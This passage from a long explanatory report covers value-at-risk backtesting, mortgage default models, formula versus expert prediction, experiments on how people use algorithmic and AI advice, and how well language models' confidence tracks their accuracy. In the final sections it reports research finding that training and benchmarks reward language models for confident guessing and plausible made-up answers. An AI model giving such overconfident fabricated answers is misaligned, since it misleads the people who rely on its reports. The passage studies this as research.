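| Morgan Stanley | 95% | 25 | 33 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 25 | 23 |
| Lehman Brothers (one year) | 95% | 13 | 4 |

UBS did worse than any of them. It had 16 breaches of its 99 percent VaR in the third quarter of 2007, its first breaches since 1998, according to Risk.net's *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*. It finished the year with 29 and had another 50 in 2008.

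The models had also been wrong in the calm years, when they overstated risk. From 2002 to 2006 the seven banks in the table reported a total of 12 breaches, when accurate models would have produced about 141. Managers may have taken this for prudence. Northstar Risk suggests that capital rules encouraged the overstatement, because a bank with too many breaches had to hold more capital, and slightly overstating its VaR could help it avoid that penalty.

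A long run of data can hide both overstated and understated risk. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) used confidential daily records from five large US banks, starting in the early 2000s for most and continuing through the crisis. Over the whole period, four of the five had a breach rate statistically indistinguishable from 1 percent. But almost all the breaches came after June 2007, when they occurred on 2.7 to 10 percent of days, often close together. The totals looked right because too few breaches in good years offset too many in bad ones, much as invented and uncounted deaths may have offset each other in Vietnam. A backtest should therefore also check whether breaches cluster.

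### A simpler model than the banks' own

The banks' models adjusted slowly because they drew on between one and five years of price history. A GARCH model, a standard tool for forecasting volatility, gives recent days more weight:

tomorrow's variance = *a* + *b* × today's variance + *c* × (today's surprise)²

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the surprise is the gap between the day's result and the expected one. Suppose *a* is 0.05, *b* is 0.85 and *c* is 0.10, with results in millions of dollars. In normal conditions the variance stays at 1, and the 99 percent VaR is about $2.3 million. If the bank then loses $4 million more than expected in a day, the variance rises to 0.05 + 0.85 + (0.10 × 4²), or 2.5, and the next day's VaR is about $3.7 million. In a ranking of the past 500 days, the same loss would only add one entry near the top.

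Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002), in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, tested this approach at six large US banks between 1998 and 2000, years before the crisis. They found that the banks' VaRs were too high on the whole, but that a cluster of losses exceeded them after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. A simple GARCH model, fitted only to each bank's past profits and losses, was at least as accurate as the bank's own model, even though the bank's model could use details of its current holdings. Simone Manganelli of the European Central Bank discussed an earlier version of the paper at a conference and answered the question in its title with "very inaccurate" in his slides (Manganelli (2001), *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*).

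The later study reached a similar result. Before the crisis, the GARCH model's breach rate averaged 0.9 percent, close to the correct 1 percent. During the crisis its rate also rose above 1 percent, but its breaches were fewer overall than those of the banks' models and showed little clustering. The difference was small at the three banks whose own models performed best.

The banks' models were still useful. At those three banks, the bank's own VaR predicted the size of the next day's profit or loss better than GARCH did, since GARCH forecasts tended to rise too much after a single bad day. A GARCH model fitted to a bank's total profit also doesn't show which holdings to sell. A bank could have kept its detailed model for that purpose and run the GARCH model beside it. If the GARCH VaR had risen well above the official one in the summer of 2007, managers would have had a reason to distrust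 the official figure.

Neither model's breach count measures how much risk a bank is taking. A backtest checks whether the bank's stated risk is accurate, so a bank can pass while taking too much risk. If a bank doubles all its holdings, its VaR and its losses both double, so the number of breaches stays the same, as Northstar Risk points out. Lehman Brothers had fewer breaches than expected and went bankrupt in September 2008. Risk.net's *Exceptions to the rule* concludes that breaches could not predict which banks would fail.

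### When lenders sell their loans

Faster updating only partly corrects statistical models of mortgage default, because lenders can change how a borrower's data relate to the risk of default. A model might predict default from the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house price. A loan officer may also know that the applicant's employer is about to close. A lender who keeps the loan has a reason to act on that knowledge, but has much less reason to if the loan will be sold to investors who see only the recorded figures.

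Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Eighty have steady jobs and default 5 percent of the time, while 20 have unstable jobs and default 40 percent of the time. Lenders who keep their loans turn away the 20, so their records show a default rate of 5 percent for that score. Lenders who sell their loans accept everyone, and the rate becomes 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40, or 12 percent. An analyst who fitted a model to the old records would still predict 5 percent, and collecting more of those records would make the analyst more confident in the wrong number.

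In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans, they increasingly set interest rates using only the information they reported to investors, and the rates became worse predictors of default. A model fitted to loans from years when lenders sold fewer of them predicted too few defaults among later loans. These errors were concentrated among borrowers for whom unreported information mattered most.

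House prices also fell much further than most forecasters had assumed, so models would have predicted too few defaults even if lenders had stayed careful. But the errors were larger for borrowers with important unreported information, which a general fall in prices would not obviously explain. This is some evidence that lenders' behaviour mattered too. It isn't conclusive, because such borrowers may also have been more exposed to falling prices.

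The economist Robert Lucas made a general version of this argument in 1976, warning that a relationship estimated under one policy may break down under another because people adjust their behaviour to the new policy. Using a model can cause the same kind of breakdown. Once investors price loans by credit score, lenders gain by finding borrowers whose scores overstate their ability to repay, and the score becomes a less reliable guide to risk. The bankers who searched for high-yielding assets that the rating programs would accept exploited a similar gap between rating and risk.

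The hamlet grades affected their own accuracy differently, because bombing made low-graded hamlets worse and so made the low grades appear correct. Analysts are more likely to notice the mortgage problem, because unexpected defaults eventually show up as errors. To detect the problem with the grades, someone had to compare hamlets that got different treatment for no good reason, which Dell and Querubin could do only because of the rounding. An organisation that wants to detect such a problem sooner can deliberately vary its treatment of a few borderline cases, where doing so is safe and ethical.

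### Formulas against experts

A model's failures do not show that people would have done better without it. Psychologists have tested this by giving an expert and a formula information about the same cases and comparing the accuracy of their predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 such comparisons on subjects that included medical diagnosis and success in education. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the expert was clearly better in 8. A later meta-analysis, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000), found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average.

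In many cases the expert did as well as the formula but usually cost more. Grove and Meehl attribute the eight cases in which experts did better partly to chance and partly to the experts having information that the formula lacked.

The comparison concerns how people combine information, so a formula may use an expert's observations. For example, an interviewer can rate how anxious a patient seems, and a formula can combine that rating with test results. Formulas do well at combining information partly because they always give the same answer to the same facts. A doctor who is tired or has just seen an unusual case may weigh those facts differently.

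Experts want to be able to overrule a formula when they know something it leaves out. Meehl's example was a formula that gives a professor a high probability of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore it. But experts see such exceptions too often. If a formula is right in 80 percent of yes-or-no cases, overruling it improves the results only when it is wrong in more than half the cases the expert picks, which is over two and a half times its usual error rate. The rating agency in Griffin and Tang's study didn't find such cases, since the securities whose ratings it adjusted most later had the worst downgrades.

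Political forecasting is closer to strategy than most of the tasks in these reviews. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 experts who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He usually asked them to assign probabilities to three outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that, as a group, they did little if any better than they would have by giving every outcome an equal chance. Simple rules that extended recent trends beat the experts, and formal statistical models did better still.

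Experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big theory, although even they did not match the best statistical models. In Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, which scored ordinary volunteers on questions with clear answers, some people forecast well year after year, and brief training helped. Experts' poor results give a government reason to ask for an adviser's record before trusting his confidence, but they do not show that political judgement is useless.

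### Why strategy is harder

Simple formulas do best when the same question comes up many times, the outcome is known soon enough to correct mistakes, and the relationship between the facts and the outcome stays stable. Many medical predictions come close to this. For example, a tumour does not change its appearance when a hospital adopts a new scoring system. VaR models get quick, plentiful feedback, but markets change, so a model that updates quickly has an advantage. Mortgage lenders have many cases but may wait years for the results, and by then they may have changed how they lend.

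A decision to send another 200,000 soldiers to Vietnam met none of these conditions. There were few comparable wars to learn from, the result would take years to become clear, and the enemy could respond to the decision. Evidence for formulas in medicine is therefore little help in judging whether a formula should make such a choice. An experienced general would not necessarily be a better guide, because people also need repeated cases and prompt feedback to learn.

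Parts of a one-off decision may still recur often enough to test. Although the Vietnam War had no set of close precedents, the Systems Analysis Office could count how many of its fights each side started. Tetlock's results also suggest using simple extrapolation as a default forecast and requiring experts to explain any departure from it. In 1967, extrapolating from past losses implied a war several times as long as Westmoreland forecast, so Johnson could have asked him what he expected the enemy to do differently.

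## Experiments on how people use advice from models and AI

A good forecast helps only if the person who receives it uses it well. Psychologists have studied this in controlled experiments, and two of their best-known findings seem to contradict each other. In some experiments, people avoid a model that predicts better than they do, while in others they follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm.

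### Aversion and appreciation

The classic evidence of algorithm aversion comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, using data such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model also forecast the students' performance. Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's forecasts compared with the true results. Others saw this comparison for their own forecasts, for both, or for neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

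People who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not, although their own errors were larger than the model's. The same happened when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which their error was almost twice the model's. Across the five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model outperform the human. Even they chose the model less often than people who had not seen its results, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that tested it.

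Seeing the model's mistakes lowered participants' confidence in it in all four of those studies, but their confidence in a human forecaster clearly fell in only one after they saw the human's mistakes, even though those were usually larger.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked people for an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise. They then measured how far each person had moved:

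weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, which was one pound off. People who thought it came from other people moved their guesses 30 percent of the way toward it on average, compared with 45 percent for those who thought it came from an algorithm. People also relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result for attraction, the researchers on average expected people to rely less on the algorithm.

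The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model's mistakes also preferred it or were indifferent. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past results, 88 percent chose the algorithm over another participant, and 66 percent chose it over themselves. People seem fairly willing to use an algorithm at first, though less so when it would replace their own judgement, and they seem to lose faith in it when they see it make mistakes.

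People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still underuse it more. In a further experiment with 671 people, some participants received the algorithm's advice, an average of 314 earlier guesses. That average is so much more reliable than one guess that they should have adopted it almost completely, but they gave it a weight of 34 percent. Others received a single person's guess and gave it a weight of 24 percent, when they should have given it about 50 percent.

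Expertise also affects how people use advice. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation and forecasting tasks to 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors, and to 301 members of the public. The professionals discounted advice from every source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. But the accuracy result rests on only three events, one of which happened after the advice had given it a 12 percent chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that experts resist advice than that resisting it generally makes them less accurate.

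### The power to adjust

People accept a model more readily if they can change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), 288 people estimated how high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. The researchers told participants that a model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then offered each group different terms for using it.

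| Terms for using the model | Share who chose it |
| --- | --- |
| No changes allowed | 32% |
| Up to 10 of the 20 forecasts changed by any amount | 73% |
| Every forecast changed by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

Participants who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by less than 5 on average. People who could adjust the forecasts were more accurate than those who could not, mainly because fewer of them relied on their own unaided guesses. In a later study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that the size of the permitted change did not affect how many people chose the model. Unlimited adjustment led to worse results in the long run than limited adjustment.

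Giving people a little control over a model therefore makes them more willing to use it, but it might do the same for a bad model. In all these experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model was better than the participants, so anything that increased its use improved their results. Researchers need to give people both good and bad advice to find out whether they can tell the difference.

### Automation bias in a national security task

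Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They could change their answers after receiving a suggestion, which the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system.

People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias was most common among people with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate their ability.

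This could be a warning against very short training courses, which might make sceptics more trusting without teaching them to recognise errors. But the researchers measured people's knowledge instead of assigning it, so the people who knew more may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public, with far less practice at the task than an air-defence officer would have.

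### When teams beat their best member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, while tasks such as writing text showed signs of gains.

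Combining a person with an AI tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. A user does worse than the AI if he overrules more of its correct answers than its wrong ones, as the hypothetical user with 75 correct decisions did. Someone who is more accurate than the AI is usually also better at judging when to overrule it. These experiments used older systems, so the average result is weak evidence about the performance of current AI. Users may still lose accuracy by overruling AI, because a stronger advisor gives them more correct answers to reject.

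Some human-AI teams do much better than either humans or AI alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* paired 23 experienced players with AI systems in a trivia tournament. The systems were built on models such as GPT-4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. The human teams' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4 percent of the time. After seeing the answers of two AI teammates, the teams were right 81.7 percent of the time. Always choosing the correct AI answer when there was one would have given only 77.6 percent.

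These conditions were favourable because the organisers wrote questions that would be hard for people and AI in different ways, and the players were experts who saw many answers from the same systems. When the two AI teammates disagreed and one was right, teams chose the correct teammate's answer 27 percent of the time early on and 75 percent later. Practice probably helped, although the comparison is observational and the questions changed between rounds.

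### Executives and entrepreneurs

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 300 managers and executives. Each looked at Nvidia's recent share prices and forecast the price a month later. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise their forecast. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their revised forecasts were worse than those of the discussion groups.

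The result is a useful but narrow warning about confident, detailed answers. The difference between the groups may be due as much to discussion improving one group's forecasts as to the chatbot worsening the other's. All participants forecast the price of the same stock, Nvidia, so their errors were not independent. If the price had risen sharply, the more optimistic group might have been more accurate.

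*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a field trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some received an AI adviser that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide. Over several months, the adviser made no clear difference to business results on average. With the adviser, owners who had been doing well before the trial improved their results by about 15 percent, but those who had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse.

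Chat logs suggested that the struggling owners had asked about harder problems, but this analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is less certain than the difference itself. An organisation that looked only at the average would have concluded that the adviser was harmless, even though it had apparently hurt the owners who most needed help.

### Ranges and confidence scores

If people cannot easily tell good advice from bad, an advisor might help by saying how uncertain it is. A useful warning makes people reject wrong advice much more often while still accepting most right advice. If they become equally less likely to accept both, the warning has only lowered their trust.

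Many experts fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Participants read facts such as unemployment figures, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while a verbal statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower reduced trust more.

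Giving a range is therefore a way to be honest with little downside, at least for official statistics. The experiments did not test whether a range helped people spot a wrong figure.

An AI system can also show its confidence in a recommendation as a percentage. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2020) in which people followed high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. A low score is useful only if the user has something better than the AI's recommendation to rely on.

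### Verbal hedges

Poelitz and colleagues tested hedges such as "I'm not sure" with 210 people in Britain. Participants read recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI system chose one from a set the person could not see. Participants decided whether to accept the AI's choice, which was right 36 percent of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions.

| What participants saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
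| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong choices | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the AI's board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, people could not tell right choices from wrong ones. Describing the piece cut acceptance of wrong choices by 21 points, because people could compare the description with what they had asked for. Adding well-placed hedges cut it by another 21 points and had little effect on acceptance of right choices.

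The researchers could place those hedges well only because they knew the answers. A real advisor has to rely on its own estimate of how uncertain it is. When the researchers used the AI's estimates, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on right choices, and acceptance of those choices dropped from 87 to 49 percent. Acceptance of wrong choices that had no hedge rose slightly, from 56 to 62 percent. That rise may be chance, but people who see hedges on some choices could plausibly take the absence of one as reassurance.

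Overall accuracy would have been a misleading test here, because any warning that made people more suspicious could have looked like an improvement. Most choices were wrong, so someone who refused them all would have been right 64 percent of the time, nearly as often as the group with well-placed hedges (about 67 percent).

The way an AI words its uncertainty may also affect how people use its advice. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared confident AI answers with hedged ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that first-person hedges in that study reduced reliance on wrong answers and that impersonal hedges were less effective. Poelitz and colleagues interpret the study less favourably, saying that hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy.

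### Marking single claims

A long answer can contain both reliable and doubtful claims, so a single warning for the whole answer may not show which claims are doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 US graduates who did not work in medicine eight difficult medical questions, with an AI answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about the AI's uncertainty. The other groups saw it as a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

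| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Final answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading the words made people more likely to agree with answers, whether right or wrong. The scores for whole answers and reasoning steps lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

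Scores for each reasoning step also discouraged checking. Participants who saw them opened a source link for 32 percent of questions, versus 56 percent for those shown no uncertainty information, and searched the web less often. A detailed account of an answer's weak points may lead people to think someone has already checked it.

The experiment does not show that marking individual claims is a bad idea. The scores came from GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model, and the researchers deliberately kept its flawed estimates, which were often too confident. The displays also ranged from a simple bar to a diagram of the argument, so the results may partly reflect their design.

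### Disclosing limitations

Users can also learn about an advisor's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in Britain who rated 15 predictions by an AI system that looks for skin cancer. Before they started, one group learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a mole could greatly change the system's prediction. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, both or neither.

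The disclosure had a small and inconsistent effect. It changed some ratings of individual predictions compared with the group that saw no examples, but it did not change trust in the system as a whole once the researchers accounted for differences between participants. The effect did not depend on whether the examples were confident or unconfident. Participants rated predictions instead of deciding whether to act on them, so the study cannot show whether the disclosure would have prevented a bad decision.

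Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introductory information they had read beforehand. Each participant rated one of five sets of cases. Which set they rated accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in how closely their case-by-case trust matched the system's performance. The introductory information accounted for only about 3 percent more.

Part of that gap probably comes from how the measure is calculated. The system performed better on some sets of cases than on others, so a person who gave every prediction a trust rating of 70 could match its performance on one set and miss on another without noticing any difference in performance. In the raw trust ratings, the two effects were much closer in size: the set of cases explained 6.4 percent of the variation and the introduction another 5.4 percent. Participants never learned which predictions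 were right, so it is unsurprising that their judgement did not improve over the 15 cases.

### Explanations

An explanation might reveal a mistake in the advisor's reasoning, or it might only make a wrong answer more persuasive. Poelitz and colleagues report that Schemmer and colleagues (2023) found that explanations led people to accept more correct advice but not to reject more incorrect advice, so they reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance.

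The trivia tournament suggests why people fail to spot bad explanations. The researchers measured 57 features of the AI systems' explanations and checked which correlated with correct answers and which with players' trust. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs that an answer was right. Players relied more on superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations or repeated words from the question.

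When an explanation cited specific evidence in the question, the AI's answer was more likely to be correct and players were more likely to trust it. Players abandoned wrong answers 12 percent more often when an explanation cited specific clues. The AI systems may have cited better evidence on easier questions, but people in the puzzle experiment also rejected more errors once they had a description they could check. Explanations seem most likely to improve judgement when they give users something to compare with what they already know.

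### Answering first

Requiring people to write down their own answer before they see a machine's advice makes it harder to accept that advice without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and other measures that force people to think in *To Trust or to Think*. As a group, the measures reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation alone, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An organisation that chose its software by user satisfaction might therefore reject the more effective design.

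Answering first may also make people stick with their mistakes. Every team in the trivia tournament answered before seeing the AI's suggestions, and teams that started with a correct answer kept it 98 percent of the time. But when one AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other offered the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5 percent of the time. Because every team answered first, we can't tell from the tournament whether teams would have switched more readily if they had seen the advice first.

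### From volunteers to commanders

Most of these experiments used members of the public, who spent less than an hour on unfamiliar tasks and had little to lose. The few studies of professionals do not suggest a simple way to adjust these results for them. Logg's security professionals used advice less than the public did, while the executives became more optimistic after consulting a chatbot. Seniority may make people less prone to one of these errors, underusing advice or relying on it too much, but more prone to the other.

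In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that the tasks used in trust experiments are a bigger problem than the participants. These experiments work best for "small-world" problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known and someone can check the answer. In a "large-world" problem, people may not know all the options or even agree on the goal. Their example is a hiker who asks an AI system which of two paths is shorter as a storm approaches. The system answers correctly, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips and is hurt. He was right to believe the answer, but he should have asked a different question or perhaps turned back.

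President Johnson had a similar problem in 1967. An advisor with perfectly calibrated forecasts of enemy losses could have helped him compare Westmoreland's three force levels, but would not have told him whether to fight a war of attrition at all unless one of them had raised that question. None of these experiments tested whether an advisor can get people to reconsider the question they are asking. For a board or a commander, that may be more useful than an advisor expressing uncertainty at the right times.

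Benk and Sokol make an argument without new data, and they accept that it is hard to judge a decision by its process when people naturally look at the outcome. The experiments still apply widely under their distinction, because large decisions contain smaller questions with checkable answers, such as how often the enemy starts a fight or how many borrowers will default. The results are most relevant to the staff who answer those questions.

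Even for those questions, the experiments leave out organisational pressure. Participants could change their minds without embarrassing a superior, and nobody rewarded them for reaching a particular answer. The analysts who counted enemy soldiers in Saigon and the risk controllers at JPMorgan did not have that freedom. A more realistic test would give officers in a war game an AI advisor with known errors, randomly vary how its uncertainty is expressed, and let the red team play freely.

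## Tests of how well AI advisors know their own limits

In the puzzle experiment, hedges helped most when the researchers, who knew the answers, decided where to put them. A real advisor has to identify its doubtful answers itself. Researchers test this ability by comparing an AI system's confidence with how often it is right.

### Scoring a stated probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose an advisor makes ten forecasts at 90 percent and six come true. Each of the six adds (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and each of the other four adds 0.9², or 0.81, so the average is 0.33. If the advisor had said 60 percent each time, each of the six would have added 0.16 and each of the other four 0.36, for an average of 0.24.

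The advisor that says 60 percent every time is perfectly calibrated, but a user who can act on only five of the ten forecasts can't use them to choose which five. Another advisor might say 80 percent for five of the events, four of which happen, and 40 percent for the other five, two of which happen. It is also calibrated, and it scores 0.20 because it can partly distinguish the events that happen from those that don't.

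AUC, or "area under the curve", measures only how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Ten forecasts, six of which come true | Brier score | Calibrated? | AUC |
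| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% every time | 0.33 | No | 0.5 |
| 60% every time | 0.24 | Yes | 0.5 |
| 80% for five (four come true), 40% for five (two come true) | 0.20 | Yes | 0.71 |

Poor calibration is easier to correct than a low AUC. If a long record shows that an advisor is right only 60 percent of the time when it states 90 percent confidence, users can adjust for that themselves, but they can't use its confidence to rank cases if it gives every case the same number. In strategy, the record is seldom long enough even to correct the calibration.

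### Where the confidence figure comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. For a short answer, the researcher can ask the model whether its answer is true and read off the probability of "true".

Token probabilities can be quite accurate, but later training can make them less so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after it learned to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred responses. Token probabilities also suit short answers better than long ones, because no single token's probability in a five-page assessment of an enemy's intentions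 is the chance that the assessment is right.

Users can ask a model how confident it is, but the reply is more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which advocates a different kind of model, argues that training teaches a language model how people sound when they are sure, but not how reliable they are when they sound that way. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they were correct.

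Larger models do better, though not consistently. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 questions and scored their stated confidence. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, newer models did not always improve on older ones, and several models did worse than a baseline of random guesses with confidence set to the odds of being right.

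That last result is less damning than it sounds. Someone who guesses on a four-option question and says "25 percent" gets a Brier score of 0.19. A model that is right 70 percent of the time but always says "95 percent" gets a worse score, 0.27, even though most people would prefer its answers. The score is still a fair reason not to use the model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

A model's internal calculations may indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the numbers that models compute internally while answering. These numbers contained a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy, but the internal pattern behind the stated confidence was almost unrelated to that estimate. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the estimate greatly improved its calibration. A model's developer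 can make this adjustment, but a ministry that rents access to the model usually can't.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, which showed that it was guessing. But when they asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered two or three. The correct number is one, so at least five of the ten answers gave the same wrong number.

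A model's repeated estimates can also agree closely when they are nearly worthless. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 predicted whether learners would get each step of a problem right. Its predictions correlated at about 0.77 from one run to the next, but at only 0.03 with what the learners did, and they were too high by an average of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving the model more context raised the correlation with the outcomes to 0.10, but it also raised the average error to 0.47. The spread of repeated answers, like the spread of repeated runs of a climate model, leaves out any mistake that all the runs share.

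### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that developers train and grade models in ways that reward guessing. They expect some errors from the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it has barely seen. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage.

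The model could still learn to answer "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, so developers can raise a model's score by training it to guess. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

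"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *t* is 0.9, a mistake loses nine points. At 80 percent confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − (0.2 × 9), or −1 point, so the model does better to abstain. The same calculation gives the rule for a user who considers accepting wrong advice nine times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

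The incentive to guess is real, but penalizing wrong answers on one test may not change how a model behaves. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, introduced negative marks in October 2026 to encourage systems to leave a problem blank rather than answer it wrongly. A system using GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten problems. A system built on Kimi K3 solved none, and every answer it submitted contained major errors. Developers probably have to build such penalties into training, and Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to encourage this.

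Human feedback adds to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. A plausible but made-up answer can therefore earn a higher reward than one that admits doubt.

### What readers infer from the wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in the models' answers. The 301 participants read a model's answers and explanations, without seeing its token probabilities, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

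| Model and type of question | AUC of token probabilities | AUC of readers' estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' own probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers could tell them apart little better than chance, so most of the information in those probabilities had not reached them. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors.

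Readers responded to phrases such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues considered only cases where the confidence a phrase expressed happened to match the model's token probabilities, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Readers' own answers did not improve, because few of them knew enough to correct the model. The models are now old, and the researchers selected the matching cases afterwards instead of testing an advisor that matched its wording to its probabilities, but the experiment shows that much of the problem is in the wording.

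Fluent prose is a poor guide to how much a language model knows, partly because the model can fill every heading of a standard intelligence assessment equally well whether it has ten sources or none. A staff officer with one weak source would struggle to do this, and his reader would notice the thin sections. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each supplied a plausible title, a university and a year, but all three titles and all three years were wrong. The detail made the answers look researched, whereas a vaguer answer might have prompted someone to check.

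### Agreeing with the user

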